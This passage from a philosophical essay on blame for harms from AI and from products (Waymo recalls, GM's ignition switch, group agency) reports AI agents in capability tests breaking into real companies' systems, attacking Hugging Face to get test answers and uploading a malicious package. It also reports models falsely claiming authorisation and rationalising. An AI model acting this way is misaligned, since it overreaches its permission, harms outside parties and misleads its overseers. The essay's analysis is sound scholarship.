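Its freeway problem followed a similar course. In April 2026 six cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On May 18 seven more entered closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo then recalled 3,871 units and finished updating their software on June 29, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November it recalled its cars for entering closed freeway lanes again, days after California had barred them from its freeways, as Sinkewicz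 (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. This recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo responded promptly each time, which counts somewhat in its favor. But a maker whose repairs have already failed has strong reason to doubt the next one, and should test it harder before putting the cars back on the road.

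Suppose a developer tests an AI model and finds that in about one task in 100,000 it deletes files it had no permission to touch. The files are trivial, so the developer releases the model anyway. A year later it releases a more capable successor, which deletes a hospital's appointment records. On the argument from notice, the developer is more to blame than it would be if it had had no warning of the behaviour. It also couldn't defend itself by saying the deletions were rare, because at ten million tasks a day, that rate would mean about a hundred unauthorised deletions daily.

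How much more the firm is to blame depends on how well the mild behaviour predicted the severe one. Waymo's feature for making way for buses had been harmless in earlier releases, so those releases gave little warning of what would happen after August 2025. A developer might argue that trivial deletions also gave little warning of serious ones. But developers expect each new model to be more capable, and customers give more capable models longer tasks and wider access, so it is usually unwise to assume that a bad habit will stay minor.

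What the developer did between the two releases matters too. If it retrained the successor, tested for deletions and found none, it has a partial excuse. If it only described the behaviour in the *system card*, the document that developers publish about a new model's tests, it has warned customers without making the model any safer. Tesla, similarly, had always told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but NHTSA was concerned that its cars did too little to make them do it.

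If notice increases blame, a developer could avoid blame by not looking for problems. Recall law partly prevents this by letting the government investigate for itself. Whether the developer's ignorance excuses it morally depends on the dispute about culpable ignorance. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the evidence of its model's January break-in, which was in the company's own files, until September, so nobody there could have taken it into account when Opus 4.7 went through similar tests. On Zimmerman and Rosen's view, that excuses the company's staff, unless someone knowingly skipped a check they ought to have made. On the more common-sense view, a company that records everything its models do but doesn't read the records can be at fault for what it would have found there.

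One of OpenAI's teams saw a more direct warning in May, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. Similarly, knowledge of General Motors' faulty ignition switch stayed with some of its staff for years.

### Whether the blame falls only on the firm

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that only the firm is to blame. They rule out blaming the lineage, because a lineage is an artefact and artefacts can't be at fault, but other agents can still be blamed. The firm chose the design, the tests and the release, but other people also make choices that lead to the harm. In the kidney case, for example, the pharmacy chain can be blamed for its decision to skip the testing.

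Users can be at fault too. According to Tesla's recall report, the driver is the vehicle's operator and must stay attentive and ready to intervene. A driver who defeats the warnings and falls asleep is to blame for doing so, and Tesla may also be to blame for making it easy. Suppliers can also be at fault. Takata made the inflators, and the nineteen carmakers chose to buy them. A company that sells flawed training data to an AI developer is in a similar position to Takata's.

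Johnson herself rejects blaming only the firm. She thinks that designers, artefacts and users "should be the focus of moral evaluation" together, because none of them produces the result alone. For her, evaluating an artefact means asking what its design makes easy or likely, which is quite different from blaming it. One might condemn a landmine, for example, because it kills children as readily as soldiers. So although she firmly denies that computers are moral agents, she still expects to find two human parties to assess, the designers and the users, and often there will be more.

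The premises also leave room for a responsibility gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* discusses Andreas Matthias, who argues that this gap is growing as computers become more complex and harder to control. Johnson would answer, correctly, that releasing something unpredictable is itself a choice, but choosing to take a risk isn't always wrong. If a drug company runs thorough trials and later discovers a side effect that affects one patient in a million, few people would blame it for taking the risk of selling the drug. A defender of the firm-only view can accept this by saying that the firm is to blame only if it chose badly. Blaming a firm for a particular harm then requires evidence that it chose badly, and calling the model a product doesn't provide that evidence.

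The case still supports a more modest conclusion, that blame belongs to whichever people or organisations chose badly and never to the product line. The firm will often deserve the largest share, since it controls training and release and sees more of the test results than anyone else. Its share may shrink if it publishes the weights and a deployer retrains the model to remove its safeguards.

### From "product" to "no agent"

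The premise that artefacts have defects and not faults is convincing for ladders and inflators because they plainly aren't agents. Applying it to AI models requires the further claim that no artefact is an agent, or at least that no model is. People who think a model or a lineage can deserve blame deny this claim, so the argument assumes the answer to the main point in dispute. They agree that firms make models and sell access to them, but they don't think this settles whether a model can act for reasons.

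If being made and sold ruled out a model's agency, it would seem to rule out the firm's too, because people create firms by filing documents, and they buy and sell them. A defender of blaming only the firm can reply that a firm consists of people, who supply the agency, though philosophers dispute whether that makes the firm itself an agent. Either way, the reply gives up the idea that being an artefact is enough to settle whether something is an agent.

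Johnson also argues, without relying on the label, that computers lack the freedom from which intentions arise. Some people answer that modern systems are *non-deterministic*, meaning that the same starting point can lead to different results, and that this may amount to freedom. Johnson replies that we can't know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. If so, the natural conclusion is that we don't know whether computers can be agents, but she draws the much stronger conclusion that they "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. Philosophers who base control on reasons-responsiveness may also reject her starting point, because their account doesn't require this kind of freedom.

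Others who reject machine agency are more cautious. Brey (2014) treats artefacts as "moral factors", things that affect what is right or wrong without being agents, but allows that some future systems, such as robots, may be capable of moral deliberation. He expects them still to lack important features of human agents. Researchers could check this prediction against the systems firms have built since.

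Recalls can't settle whether an AI system is a moral agent. The procedure only requires a safety defect and a maker to fix it, so officials could recall the software in the same way if it were one. In its school bus report, Waymo wrote that the driving system determined that it might be in the way and then "reasoned that it should proceed". The company may have meant this as engineering shorthand. It filed the report under the rules for defective equipment, and NHTSA didn't need to ask whether the system had really reasoned.

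## Finding fault when many people contributed

A company's decision to release a dangerous product usually consists of hundreds of smaller decisions by people who may never have met. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody, and Thompson thinks both responses distort responsibility. The person at the top may have had no way to prevent the harm, and blaming everybody treats the employee who ignored a warning the same as the one who wrote it.

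Thompson asks two questions about each person: whether something they did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Much of his work examines the excuses that people in organisations give. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true in an office where employees are easy to replace. But Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility* that every possible replacement could say the same, so anyone who accepts the excuse must excuse them all. An official who says "I had no choice" usually means that circumstances had narrowed the options, and others can still judge how the official chose among those that remained.

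The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to software in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). "Accountability in an Algorithmic Society" (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) sets out the levels at which she saw it arise. No one person in a software company is responsible for all its decisions. Separate teams write separate parts of a program and borrow others from outside. The program depends on other programs, and if it controls a machine, the harm may come from the code, the hardware or the connection between them. Nissenbaum feared that nobody would step forward to answer for such harms, sometimes because people were honestly confused and sometimes because the confusion suited them.

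Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more strictly in their 2015 book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think it occurs only when a collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but no individual in it can. A harm doesn't qualify just because its culprits are hard to trace. They also distinguish five senses of responsibility, including blameworthiness, liability and the obligation to see that something happens, and describe a version of the problem for each. Someone in an organisation might therefore have to pay for a harm even though nobody there deserves blame for it.

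### A case with numbers

Suppose everyone involved with the kidney chatbot had been fairly careful. The chatbot answers 600,000 questions a year from people with kidney disease and prevents many more injuries than it causes. The companies require a safety review only for decisions that will probably add at least one injury per million answers. Six people each make a decision below this limit.

| Person | Decision | Injuries added per million answers |
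|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Leaves some outdated dosage tables in a collection of medical texts | 0.8 |
| Training engineer | Cuts the training on rare conditions to save time | 0.9 |
| Outside evaluator | Tests 200 kidney questions instead of 2,000 | 0.7 |
| Release manager | Approves the model after reading only a summary of the tests | 0.8 |
| Pharmacy's web designer | Shortens the advice to consult a pharmacist | 0.9 |
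| Pharmacist | Checks a sample of answers monthly instead of weekly | 0.9 |

Together the decisions add 5 injuries per million answers, which puts three people in hospital every year. No single decision adds more than about one injury every two years. If blame begins only at the limit, nobody is to blame, even though the total is five times the limit.

One could reply that the limit is in the wrong place. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no noticeable difference by itself. That is convincing when people know about the set, but it is hard on the web designer, who had no idea what the data supplier had done. It makes more sense to criticise the rule, because it limits each decision but not the total. If somebody had the job of adding up the last column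 but didn't, that person is at fault. If nobody had the job, the fault may lie with whoever organised the work without assigning it.

Thompson argues that people who know an organisation's structure is dangerous, and have the power to change it, are responsible for what happens if they leave it alone. He calls this *design responsibility*. He admits that a search for past designers can run into the problem of many hands again, since structures grow over years and some of the designers will have left. He therefore wants organisations to appoint overseers in advance, so that people will know whom to blame next time. The overseers need to be independent and well informed, but he concedes that these aims conflict, because the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends in it.

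The contributions in the table are added together, but in real cases they can interact. In TU Delft's teaching example *The Problem of Many Hands*, a new fire-resistant material becomes carcinogenic on contact with washing powder, and a fire brigade employee dies of cancer. The researcher who studied the material, the designer who made uniforms from it and the director who hired the designer had each done something harmless by itself.

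Several people can also be plainly at fault for a harm that none of them could have prevented alone. *Being implicated*, a philosophical paper on guilt and indignation over outcomes, describes three passers-by who hear a man calling for help from under a fallen beam and walk on because the weather is unpleasant. Any two of them could have saved him, but one alone could neither have moved the beam nor fetched help. Each can truthfully say, "He would have died whatever I did." It still seems right to be indignant with all three over his death, so blame for an outcome can't require that one person's conduct alone explains it.

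### The General Motors ignition switch

In real disasters some of the contributors have usually been careless or worse. Investigators have documented how General Motors took more than a decade to recall small cars with a faulty ignition switch. The key could slip out of the "Run" position while the car was moving, for example when the driver's knee brushed it. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

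GM admitted many of the facts in a settlement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). GM's specification for the ignition switch required a torque, or turning force, of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key, and the switch fell short of that in the supplier's early tests. In 2002 the engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. GM put the switch into the Saturn Ion and, from 2004, the Chevrolet Cobalt.

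Drivers, journalists and GM employees soon reported stalls. The lawyer Anton Valukas later investigated GM's response for its board. According to his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), GM warned dealers in February 2005, but not consumers, and suggested that drivers take unneeded items off their key rings. In March the engineers took proposals to two committees. One presentation listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

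The engineers debated cost because they didn't think the stalls were a safety problem. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told the Senate that the people who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 didn't understand that the airbags would fail when the key slipped. If so, one engineer knew the switch was below specification and many others knew it slipped, but the people considering the repair didn't know how deadly the combination was.

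In April 2006 the engineer in charge approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so anyone who looked up the part would have concluded that every model year had the same switch. From 2007 other GM staff tried to work out why airbags weren't inflating in Cobalts, but for years they couldn't explain why the accident figures changed so sharply with the 2008 model. Valukas found that the engineer had told them he never changed the switch. The engineer said he didn't remember approving the change, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the old and new switches apart and compared them. GM took another ten months to announce the recall.

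A committee that included three vice presidents was formally responsible for ordering recalls, and it normally decided within about a week of the committees below it. But from the spring of 2012, when some employees knew that the switch could disable airbags, staff kept the matter out of this process for about 20 months while they prepared answers for the regulator and the press. Responsibility was less clear in the earlier engineering committees. Valukas wrote that they rarely kept minutes and that "No single person owned any decision" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2014). One executive described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then does nothing.

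GM dismissed fifteen employees, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior lawyer in charge of product liability cases, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Valukas cleared the chief executive, Mary Barra, and found no deliberate cover-up. In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor, and prosecutors deferred the criminal charges for three years. They charged no individuals, PropertyCasualty360 (2015) reported. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by then, but IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) puts the confirmed toll at 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries.

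Valukas was not disinterested, since his law firm was GM's outside counsel and he went on to represent GM in the settlement. His finding that there was no cover-up is hard to reconcile with the charge that GM schemed to hide the defect, or with GM's admission that it failed to disclose the defect and misled consumers. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that senior managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect all along. If that is true, the engineers' ignorance about the airbags is a much weaker excuse, since a stall at speed is dangerous in itself. The company's own account is most reliable where it counts against the company, as on the part number and the committees.

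### What blaming "GM" adds

The engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, shares the blame with others, although Fortune (2014) treated his story as evidence of "the damage one man can wreak". He approved a switch that he knew was below specification, and his unmarked change misled investigators for years. But other people rejected the cheaper key and kept the problem away from the vice presidents in 2012, and they are to blame for that.

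Thompson thinks some blame would be left over even if investigators blamed every individual exactly as much as they deserved, because the harm would still exceed the sum of their faults. But harm can far exceed fault even when only one person is involved, as when a driver glances at a phone and kills a family. So the gap between harm and fault doesn't by itself show that GM is also to blame.

The better reason to blame GM is that some of the faults lay in how its employees worked together. Valukas found that they were reluctant to put safety concerns in writing, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Knowledge that should have been brought together stayed scattered. American courts have sometimes combined such knowledge, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where an appeals court let a jury treat a bank's knowledge as the sum of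 what its employees knew. That is a legal device, and the dispute about corporate agency is partly about whether a company can know something in the morally important sense when no single person in it does.

Blaming GM also identifies a party that can compensate victims and reorganise itself. But "GM" has referred to two companies, and in the settlement the one that emerged from bankruptcy in July 2009 stated that it did not take responsibility for what the old one had done or known. The fined company's owners also included people who had bought shares years after the switch went into production. Customers don't seem to have punished the company much, since its American sales rose 5.3% in 2014, the year of the recalls (Michigan Public, 2015).

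Managers may learn less from an investigation that names only their organisation. Thompson makes this criticism of the September 11 commission, which declined to judge the officials who made the key decisions. Its co-chair feared that naming them would split the commission and that newspapers would report nothing else. Companies that use blameless postmortems, as Anthropic does, have a similar worry that employees will hide mistakes if they are blamed for them. But an investigator can protect people who report a problem honestly and still name someone who gives a false account of it.

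### Whether a firm can be at fault as a body

In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), Peter French argued that a corporation can be responsible for what it does because it acts on reasons of its own. Each corporation has an *internal decision structure*, made up of a chart of positions and levels and rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's. In French's example, executives of Gulf Oil vote for the company to join a uranium cartel. Each may have private motives, but if they follow the procedures and the vote fits company policy, French thinks the company has joined the cartel for its own reasons.

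A critic may answer that this merely renames the executives' decision. But Christian List and Philip Pettit show in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's judgment can differ from those of its members. Suppose an AI company's release committee votes on three questions and releases a model if each gets a majority of yes votes.

| | Safe on medical questions? | Hard to misuse? | Monitoring ready? | Release it? |
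|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

The committee releases the model even though every member thinks the company shouldn't. If the members decided the release by voting on it directly, the committee would refuse a model that it had judged to pass on every count, and could give no consistent reason for refusing. List and Pettit conclude that a group that wants to be consistent must sometimes accept judgments that its members reject. In 2007 Pettit went further and argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees report in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that Pettit calls this "the problem of no hands", but they think such conclusions are too quick. Ana, Ben and Chloe could all see the result, so if they kept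 quiet about it, they share the blame for the release.

In "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do" (1983), Manuel Velasquez argues that an agent is morally responsible for an act only if it forms the intention and carries it out with its own body. A corporation has no body, and the employees who act for it have their own minds and can refuse. He thinks talk of a company's intentions is a figure of speech. He also objects that blaming the company shields the guilty and burdens innocent people, a worry about fairness that recurs in the debates covered by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*.

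The demand for a body seems too strict, because a gangster who orders a killing is to blame for it even though someone else pulls the trigger. Velasquez can answer that the gangster at least has a mind and so can intend the killing. The disagreement is then about whether a company's rules, votes and records can take the place of a mind. Amy Sepinwall (2017) argues that companies aren't proper targets of blame because they can't feel guilt. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess (2017) argue that a company's structure can play the same role that guilt plays in a person. After 2014 GM apologised, compensated victims and changed its procedures, which fits their view, but fear of prosecution would have led it to do much the same.

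Thompson doubts that it matters much whether an organisation is a moral agent, since a government can fine it either way. That is correct about fines and compensation but less convincing about blame, because if Velasquez is right, "GM is to blame" is only shorthand for blaming people, and in a case like the table of six there would be nobody to blame. If rules and votes can make a company an agent, it also becomes harder to deny that an AI model is one just because it lacks a body or a brain. List drew a similar parallel between groups and AI systems in a 2021 paper.

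### The people behind a model

More people contribute to an AI model than to an ignition switch, and many of them work for different companies. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes a chain from the developers of the most advanced models, through the companies that build applications on them, to the users. Auditors, benchmark designers and *red teams*, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, work alongside this chain.

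The first contributors are the people who produce and collect data. A supplier who conceals known errors is at fault, but one who sells ordinary text may not know what a developer will use it for. If a model reflects a bias in the English language, some responsibility might extend to all English speakers, past and present, as the philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* suggests, but blame spread that widely wouldn't help a patient.

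The people who train a model have much more control. As Cooper and colleagues describe, they train many versions and keep the "best", judged by a measure they chose themselves. If that measure is average accuracy, they can end up keeping a model that does badly on the few questions about kidney disease. A release committee knows only what others tell it, but it can stop the release, so it is responsible for asking. Outside evaluators know the tests well but usually have no power over the release. They can be at fault for a bad test, and Irregular shared in the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet.

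A deployer decides what job the model will do. Large developers build their models for many purposes, and Cooper and colleagues note that harm can arise from the gap between that general design and a particular use. If the developer never said what the model was unfit for and the deployer didn't check, they share the blame. When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can *fine-tune* it, or train it further, for their own ends. Someone who does this to remove the safeguards deserves most of the blame for any harm that results. But if removing them is easy and the developer knows that somebody will do it, the developer has contributed too.

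Users can be at fault when they trick a model into helping with a crime, but they are sometimes blamed for failures they had no real chance of preventing. Percy and d'Avila Garcez imagine a therapist who supervises many chatbots and takes over when one produces an alarming answer. The therapist will be held responsible if something goes wrong, but may be unable to watch all the conversations closely enough to prevent it.

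AI models can now bring in more contributors themselves. Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in 2026, describes an AI agent that splits up a request and passes the parts to agents built by other companies. No human chose that combination of agents, and there is often no record of what they exchanged. Agents can also hire people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses online platforms through which an agent can pay someone to run an errand without that person learning that it is part of a crime.

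These contributors don't form one organisation. Van de Poel and colleagues use the term *occasional collection* for people who share no aim but could reasonably be expected to band together against a harm. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* makes a strong case that a mere collection bears no responsibility beyond that of its members, because nothing binds them into one agent. So even if French is right about GM, his argument doesn't justify blaming "the AI industry" as a body. Blame has to go to particular firms and people, so records of who did what are very important. Cooper and colleagues think tracing harms through borrowed models is a technical problem that engineers can solve.

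### The responsibility gap

The responsibility gap that Andreas Matthias described in 2004 is a more fundamental problem, because it can arise even with only one firm and one user. In Krook's summary of the argument, manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but it seems unfair to blame them for what a machine has learned to do by itself, and the user is no better able to predict it. Society must therefore either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

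Daniel Tigard argues in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) that there is no responsibility gap. He points out that responsibility comes in several forms, including attributability, answerability and accountability, and thinks people can usually find at least one that applies. This usefully corrects Matthias, who treats responsibility as a single thing that is either present or absent. But a patient who wants to know who wronged them won't be satisfied to learn that somebody can explain the software. Tigard's argument doesn't establish that someone can always be blamed in the full sense.

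Others argue, much as Johnson does, that knowingly taking a risk is enough for blame. A drunk driver doesn't know whom the car will hit, but nobody accepts this as an excuse. This argument is weak because some risks are worth taking, as the case of the drug company with the rare side effect shows.

A more modest reply is that sometimes nobody is to blame, but the victim can still be owed something. Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People would think something was wrong with him if he felt no more than a bystander would, or did no more for the parents. A firm whose model injures someone can likewise owe an explanation, an apology and a repair. Vehicle recalls already require repairs without any finding of fault.

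### Harms foreseen in kind but not in detail

Matthias's argument is strongest if blame requires someone to foresee the particular act. Thompson rejects that requirement for executives. They can be to blame for a subordinate's mistake they didn't predict if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as when an oil company rewards its drilling crews for speed. Thompson's standard also suits AI developers, who can rarely predict the particular sentence a model will write but often know well what sorts of mistakes it makes.

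The answer depends on how broadly one describes the kind of harm a developer had to foresee. Every developer knows that "something may go wrong", and if that were enough, every accident would be blameworthy. But blaming OpenAI shouldn't require that someone there predicted agents would attack Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. A sensible standard is whether the developer knew enough to choose a precaution that would have worked. The warning that one OpenAI team had in May was enough, because a test environment with no working route to the internet would have prevented an attack on any outside target. The warning didn't reach the people running the tests, but that is a weak excuse for the company, because information often gets lost between teams, as it did at GM, and competent managers plan for it.

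Developers who know their system's error rate can't claim that its errors were unforeseeable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can say that they always expected some misses, as programmers once said that bugs were inevitable. But this means they knew that six in every hundred patients would be misdiagnosed, even if they didn't know which ones. They can defend themselves only by showing that the benefits justified the error rate, that they warned doctors and that they couldn't reasonably have lowered the rate.

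If a harm was foreseeable in kind and somebody neglected a reasonable precaution, the argument from risk still holds and Matthias's responsibility gap mostly closes. If nobody neglected one, nobody acted wrongly and so nobody is to blame, though the duties to explain and repair remain. A true gap arises only in a rarer case, where a model does serious wrong of a kind that careful developers had no reason to expect and its victims are still right to think that someone wronged them. Anyone who believes such cases exist must either accept that there is nobody to blame or consider whether the model could be to blame.

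## The case for blaming the model itself

Whether a model can be to blame depends partly on what people respond to when they blame someone. The philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, approached this question through everyday feelings. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness *reactive attitudes* because they are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that other people show. They rest on a demand that others treat us with some goodwill.

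An excuse such as "he was pushed" removes resentment over a single act. We tend to take what Strawson called the *objective attitude* towards someone who is exempt altogether, such as a young child, and see them as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". We can fight or negotiate with them, but we can't really quarrel or reason with them.

AI developers often take the objective attitude to their models. After the break-ins, OpenAI locked its research model away and Anthropic searched its training data for a cause. Other attitudes might still fit. Strawson pointed out that people sometimes take the objective attitude to normal adults too, as a matter of policy or to escape the strain of being involved with them. Resenting a ladder is pointless because it can't take in a demand, but a language model can at least read a complaint, discuss whether it is fair and behave differently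 for the rest of the conversation.

The blogger Tim Duffy argues in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?* that large language models (LLMs) already meet most of the conditions for praise and blame. Whether a model changes its mind depends on how good the argument is, and models often raise moral considerations unprompted, for example by weighing both sides' interests when a user asks for help with a quarrel. Duffy thinks models have about as much free will as people do, since weights, input text and chance determine what a model does much as genes, surroundings and chance determine what a person does. Some theories hold that only a being with human-like consciousness can deserve blame. Duffy has no idea whether models meet that condition, but gives more weight to theories that focus on what holding someone responsible achieves.

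### Companies as a precedent

People already hold firms and states responsible for what they do, and List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems are similar in the ways that matter. List counts something as an *intentional agent* if it has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. Social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them, which List takes as a provisional reason to think that they really have them. He thinks advanced AI systems are intentional agents too, and describes a company as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics.

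The break-ins fit this picture. It is hard to explain why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in particular without mentioning that they wanted the answers to a test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. A sceptic can accept that explanation and still doubt that there was anyone who wanted the answers. The online essay *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that until recently, anything that could give reasons for its conduct was something people could also hold to account. Nobody needed to ask whether something could give reasons without being accountable, as may be true of language models. List's reason is only provisional, so it doesn't rule this out.

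Blame requires more than intentional agency, since a fox that steals a chicken is an intentional agent but isn't to blame. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit add that the agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge what is right and wrong about the options, and have enough control to choose between them. List therefore claims only that an AI system that met such requirements could be responsible for what it does.

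List also wants to hold such systems responsible to avoid gaps in responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks the way to avoid this shortfall is to hold the company itself responsible. He thinks AI systems could leave a similar gap even if everyone involved had been careful.

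List argues that building an AI system does not automatically make people responsible for what it does, since parents also make their children who they are, and nobody normally blames them for what their adult children do. He holds that people are responsible for an AI system's conduct only so far as they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if engineers had made them capable of moral agency or someone had agreed to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that the demand for moral machines is too onerous and that there are other ways to check an AI system's quality.

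One weakness of the ferry argument is that having nobody to blame doesn't make a model fit for blame. Nobody blames the earth when an earthquake kills thousands. List answers that a harm done by a company or an AI system, unlike an earthquake, comes from an agent's choice. That answer works only if models can judge and control what they do, and researchers now have some experimental evidence on whether they can.

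### What models did when researchers changed the evidence

Anthropic ran the experiments for its September assessment of the break-ins, using transcripts of everything the models read, wrote and did over runs of 10 to 34 hours. Researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, sometimes edited the text before the cut, and had the same model continue from there many times, a method they call *resampling*.

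The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined God rewinding the universe a thousand times to the moment before Alice decides whether to lie. She lies in some replays and tells the truth in others, which van Inwagen thought would make her decision look like a matter of chance. The same worry applies to Opus 4.7, which went after the real company in about 69% of re-runs from the same point. That variation doesn't show control, and a better sign would be whether the rate changes when the reasons change.

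| Model | What the researchers changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted on the real company's site in 69% of re-runs |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a business several years old | Acted on the site in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner on the company's system forbidding access | Acted on the site in 23%, nearly always just to read it |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a forceful note in the user's instructions forbidding access | Left the site alone every time |
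| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Wrote more often that it might be real (88%, up from 11%) but carried on about as often |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that it was reaching a live host on the public internet | Never uploaded its malicious package by the original route, but looked for a simulated route in 22% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder to stay within the task, as the last thing it read | Stopped at once in 90% |
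| Mythos 5 | Put the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | Nothing | Stood down in 5.5% |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Never stood down |
| Research model | Began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | Stood down every time |

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) sets out an influential version of the idea that control means responding to reasons. On their account, an agent must recognise reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern and be capable of acting on at least some of them. It needn't act on every good reason, because an agent that ignored one would then lack control and couldn't be blamed for ignoring it.

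Opus 4.7 does fairly well by this standard, since it did less as the prohibition became clearer. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but the model had already accepted that it was. Its failure was what we would call carelessness in a person. It rarely considered whether it had permission, and raised questions of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs. When researchers interrupted it to ask whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had granted it, it always conceded that nobody had allowed it to attack a real company.

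Mythos 5 is a harder case because signs that it was on the real internet changed what it wrote but not what it did. When separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas the model had treated about 1% that way during the incident. So it could read the evidence correctly, but its reading became biased during the task. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, which would also explain why the reminder lost so much of its effect within three turns. When Mythos 5 admitted a chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back only 7% of the time. People call this rationalising in a person and usually count it against that person.

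A critic can say that these models were obeying commands, as a well-trained dog does, rather than responding to moral reasons. Opus 4.7 may have stopped because the note forbade access, without seeing anything wrong in deleting a stranger's account. To test this, researchers would need to keep the permission the same and vary the harm, for example by making the records a hospital's. The research model comes closest to passing such a test. It stood down only when there was some sign that the victims were real people, which matters morally, and it always did so when its own reasoning started from the premise that they were real. But it described the company as out of scope, so it may have been following the rules of the exercise.

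Anthropic also urges caution about the numbers because edited transcripts can't fully reproduce the original conditions, the re-runs began with the model's earlier misbehaviour in view, and other AI models classified most of the results. The company trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. The fall from 69% to zero for Opus 4.7 is therefore better evidence than the exact 5.5% figure for the research model.

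### Sanctions for agents that may feel nothing

Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to penalise AIs whether or not they understand right and wrong. They argue that penalties for people won't prevent enough harm. The person behind an AI agent may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful owner can't know exactly what the agent is aiming at. Developers correct a model's behaviour and hope that it learns the right lesson, but it may learn the wrong one, just as a puppy scolded for peeing in the living room may conclude that the bedroom is fine. Owners could check every decision their agents make, but that would remove most of the reason for having agents.

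The authors think the law needs to identify AIs in two ways. *Thin identity* ties everything an AI does to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. *Thick identity* divides AIs into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalize the unit that did wrong.

They explain thick identity with twins. Whenever Anna or Betty misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. Now suppose both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty does, and the law can deter them only by punishing both, as if they were one agent. For AIs, then, the right unit to blame depends on how the copies share goals.

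Since nobody can read those goals off a model's weights, the authors propose a legal entity that would sort AIs by their goals without anyone having to inspect them. They call it an algorithmic corporation, or *A-corp*, and it would work as follows:

1. A human sets up the A-corp and publicly registers as its owner. Any change of owner must also go on the public record.
2. The A-corp receives a unique digital certificate. An act counts in law as the A-corp's own only if it carries the certificate.
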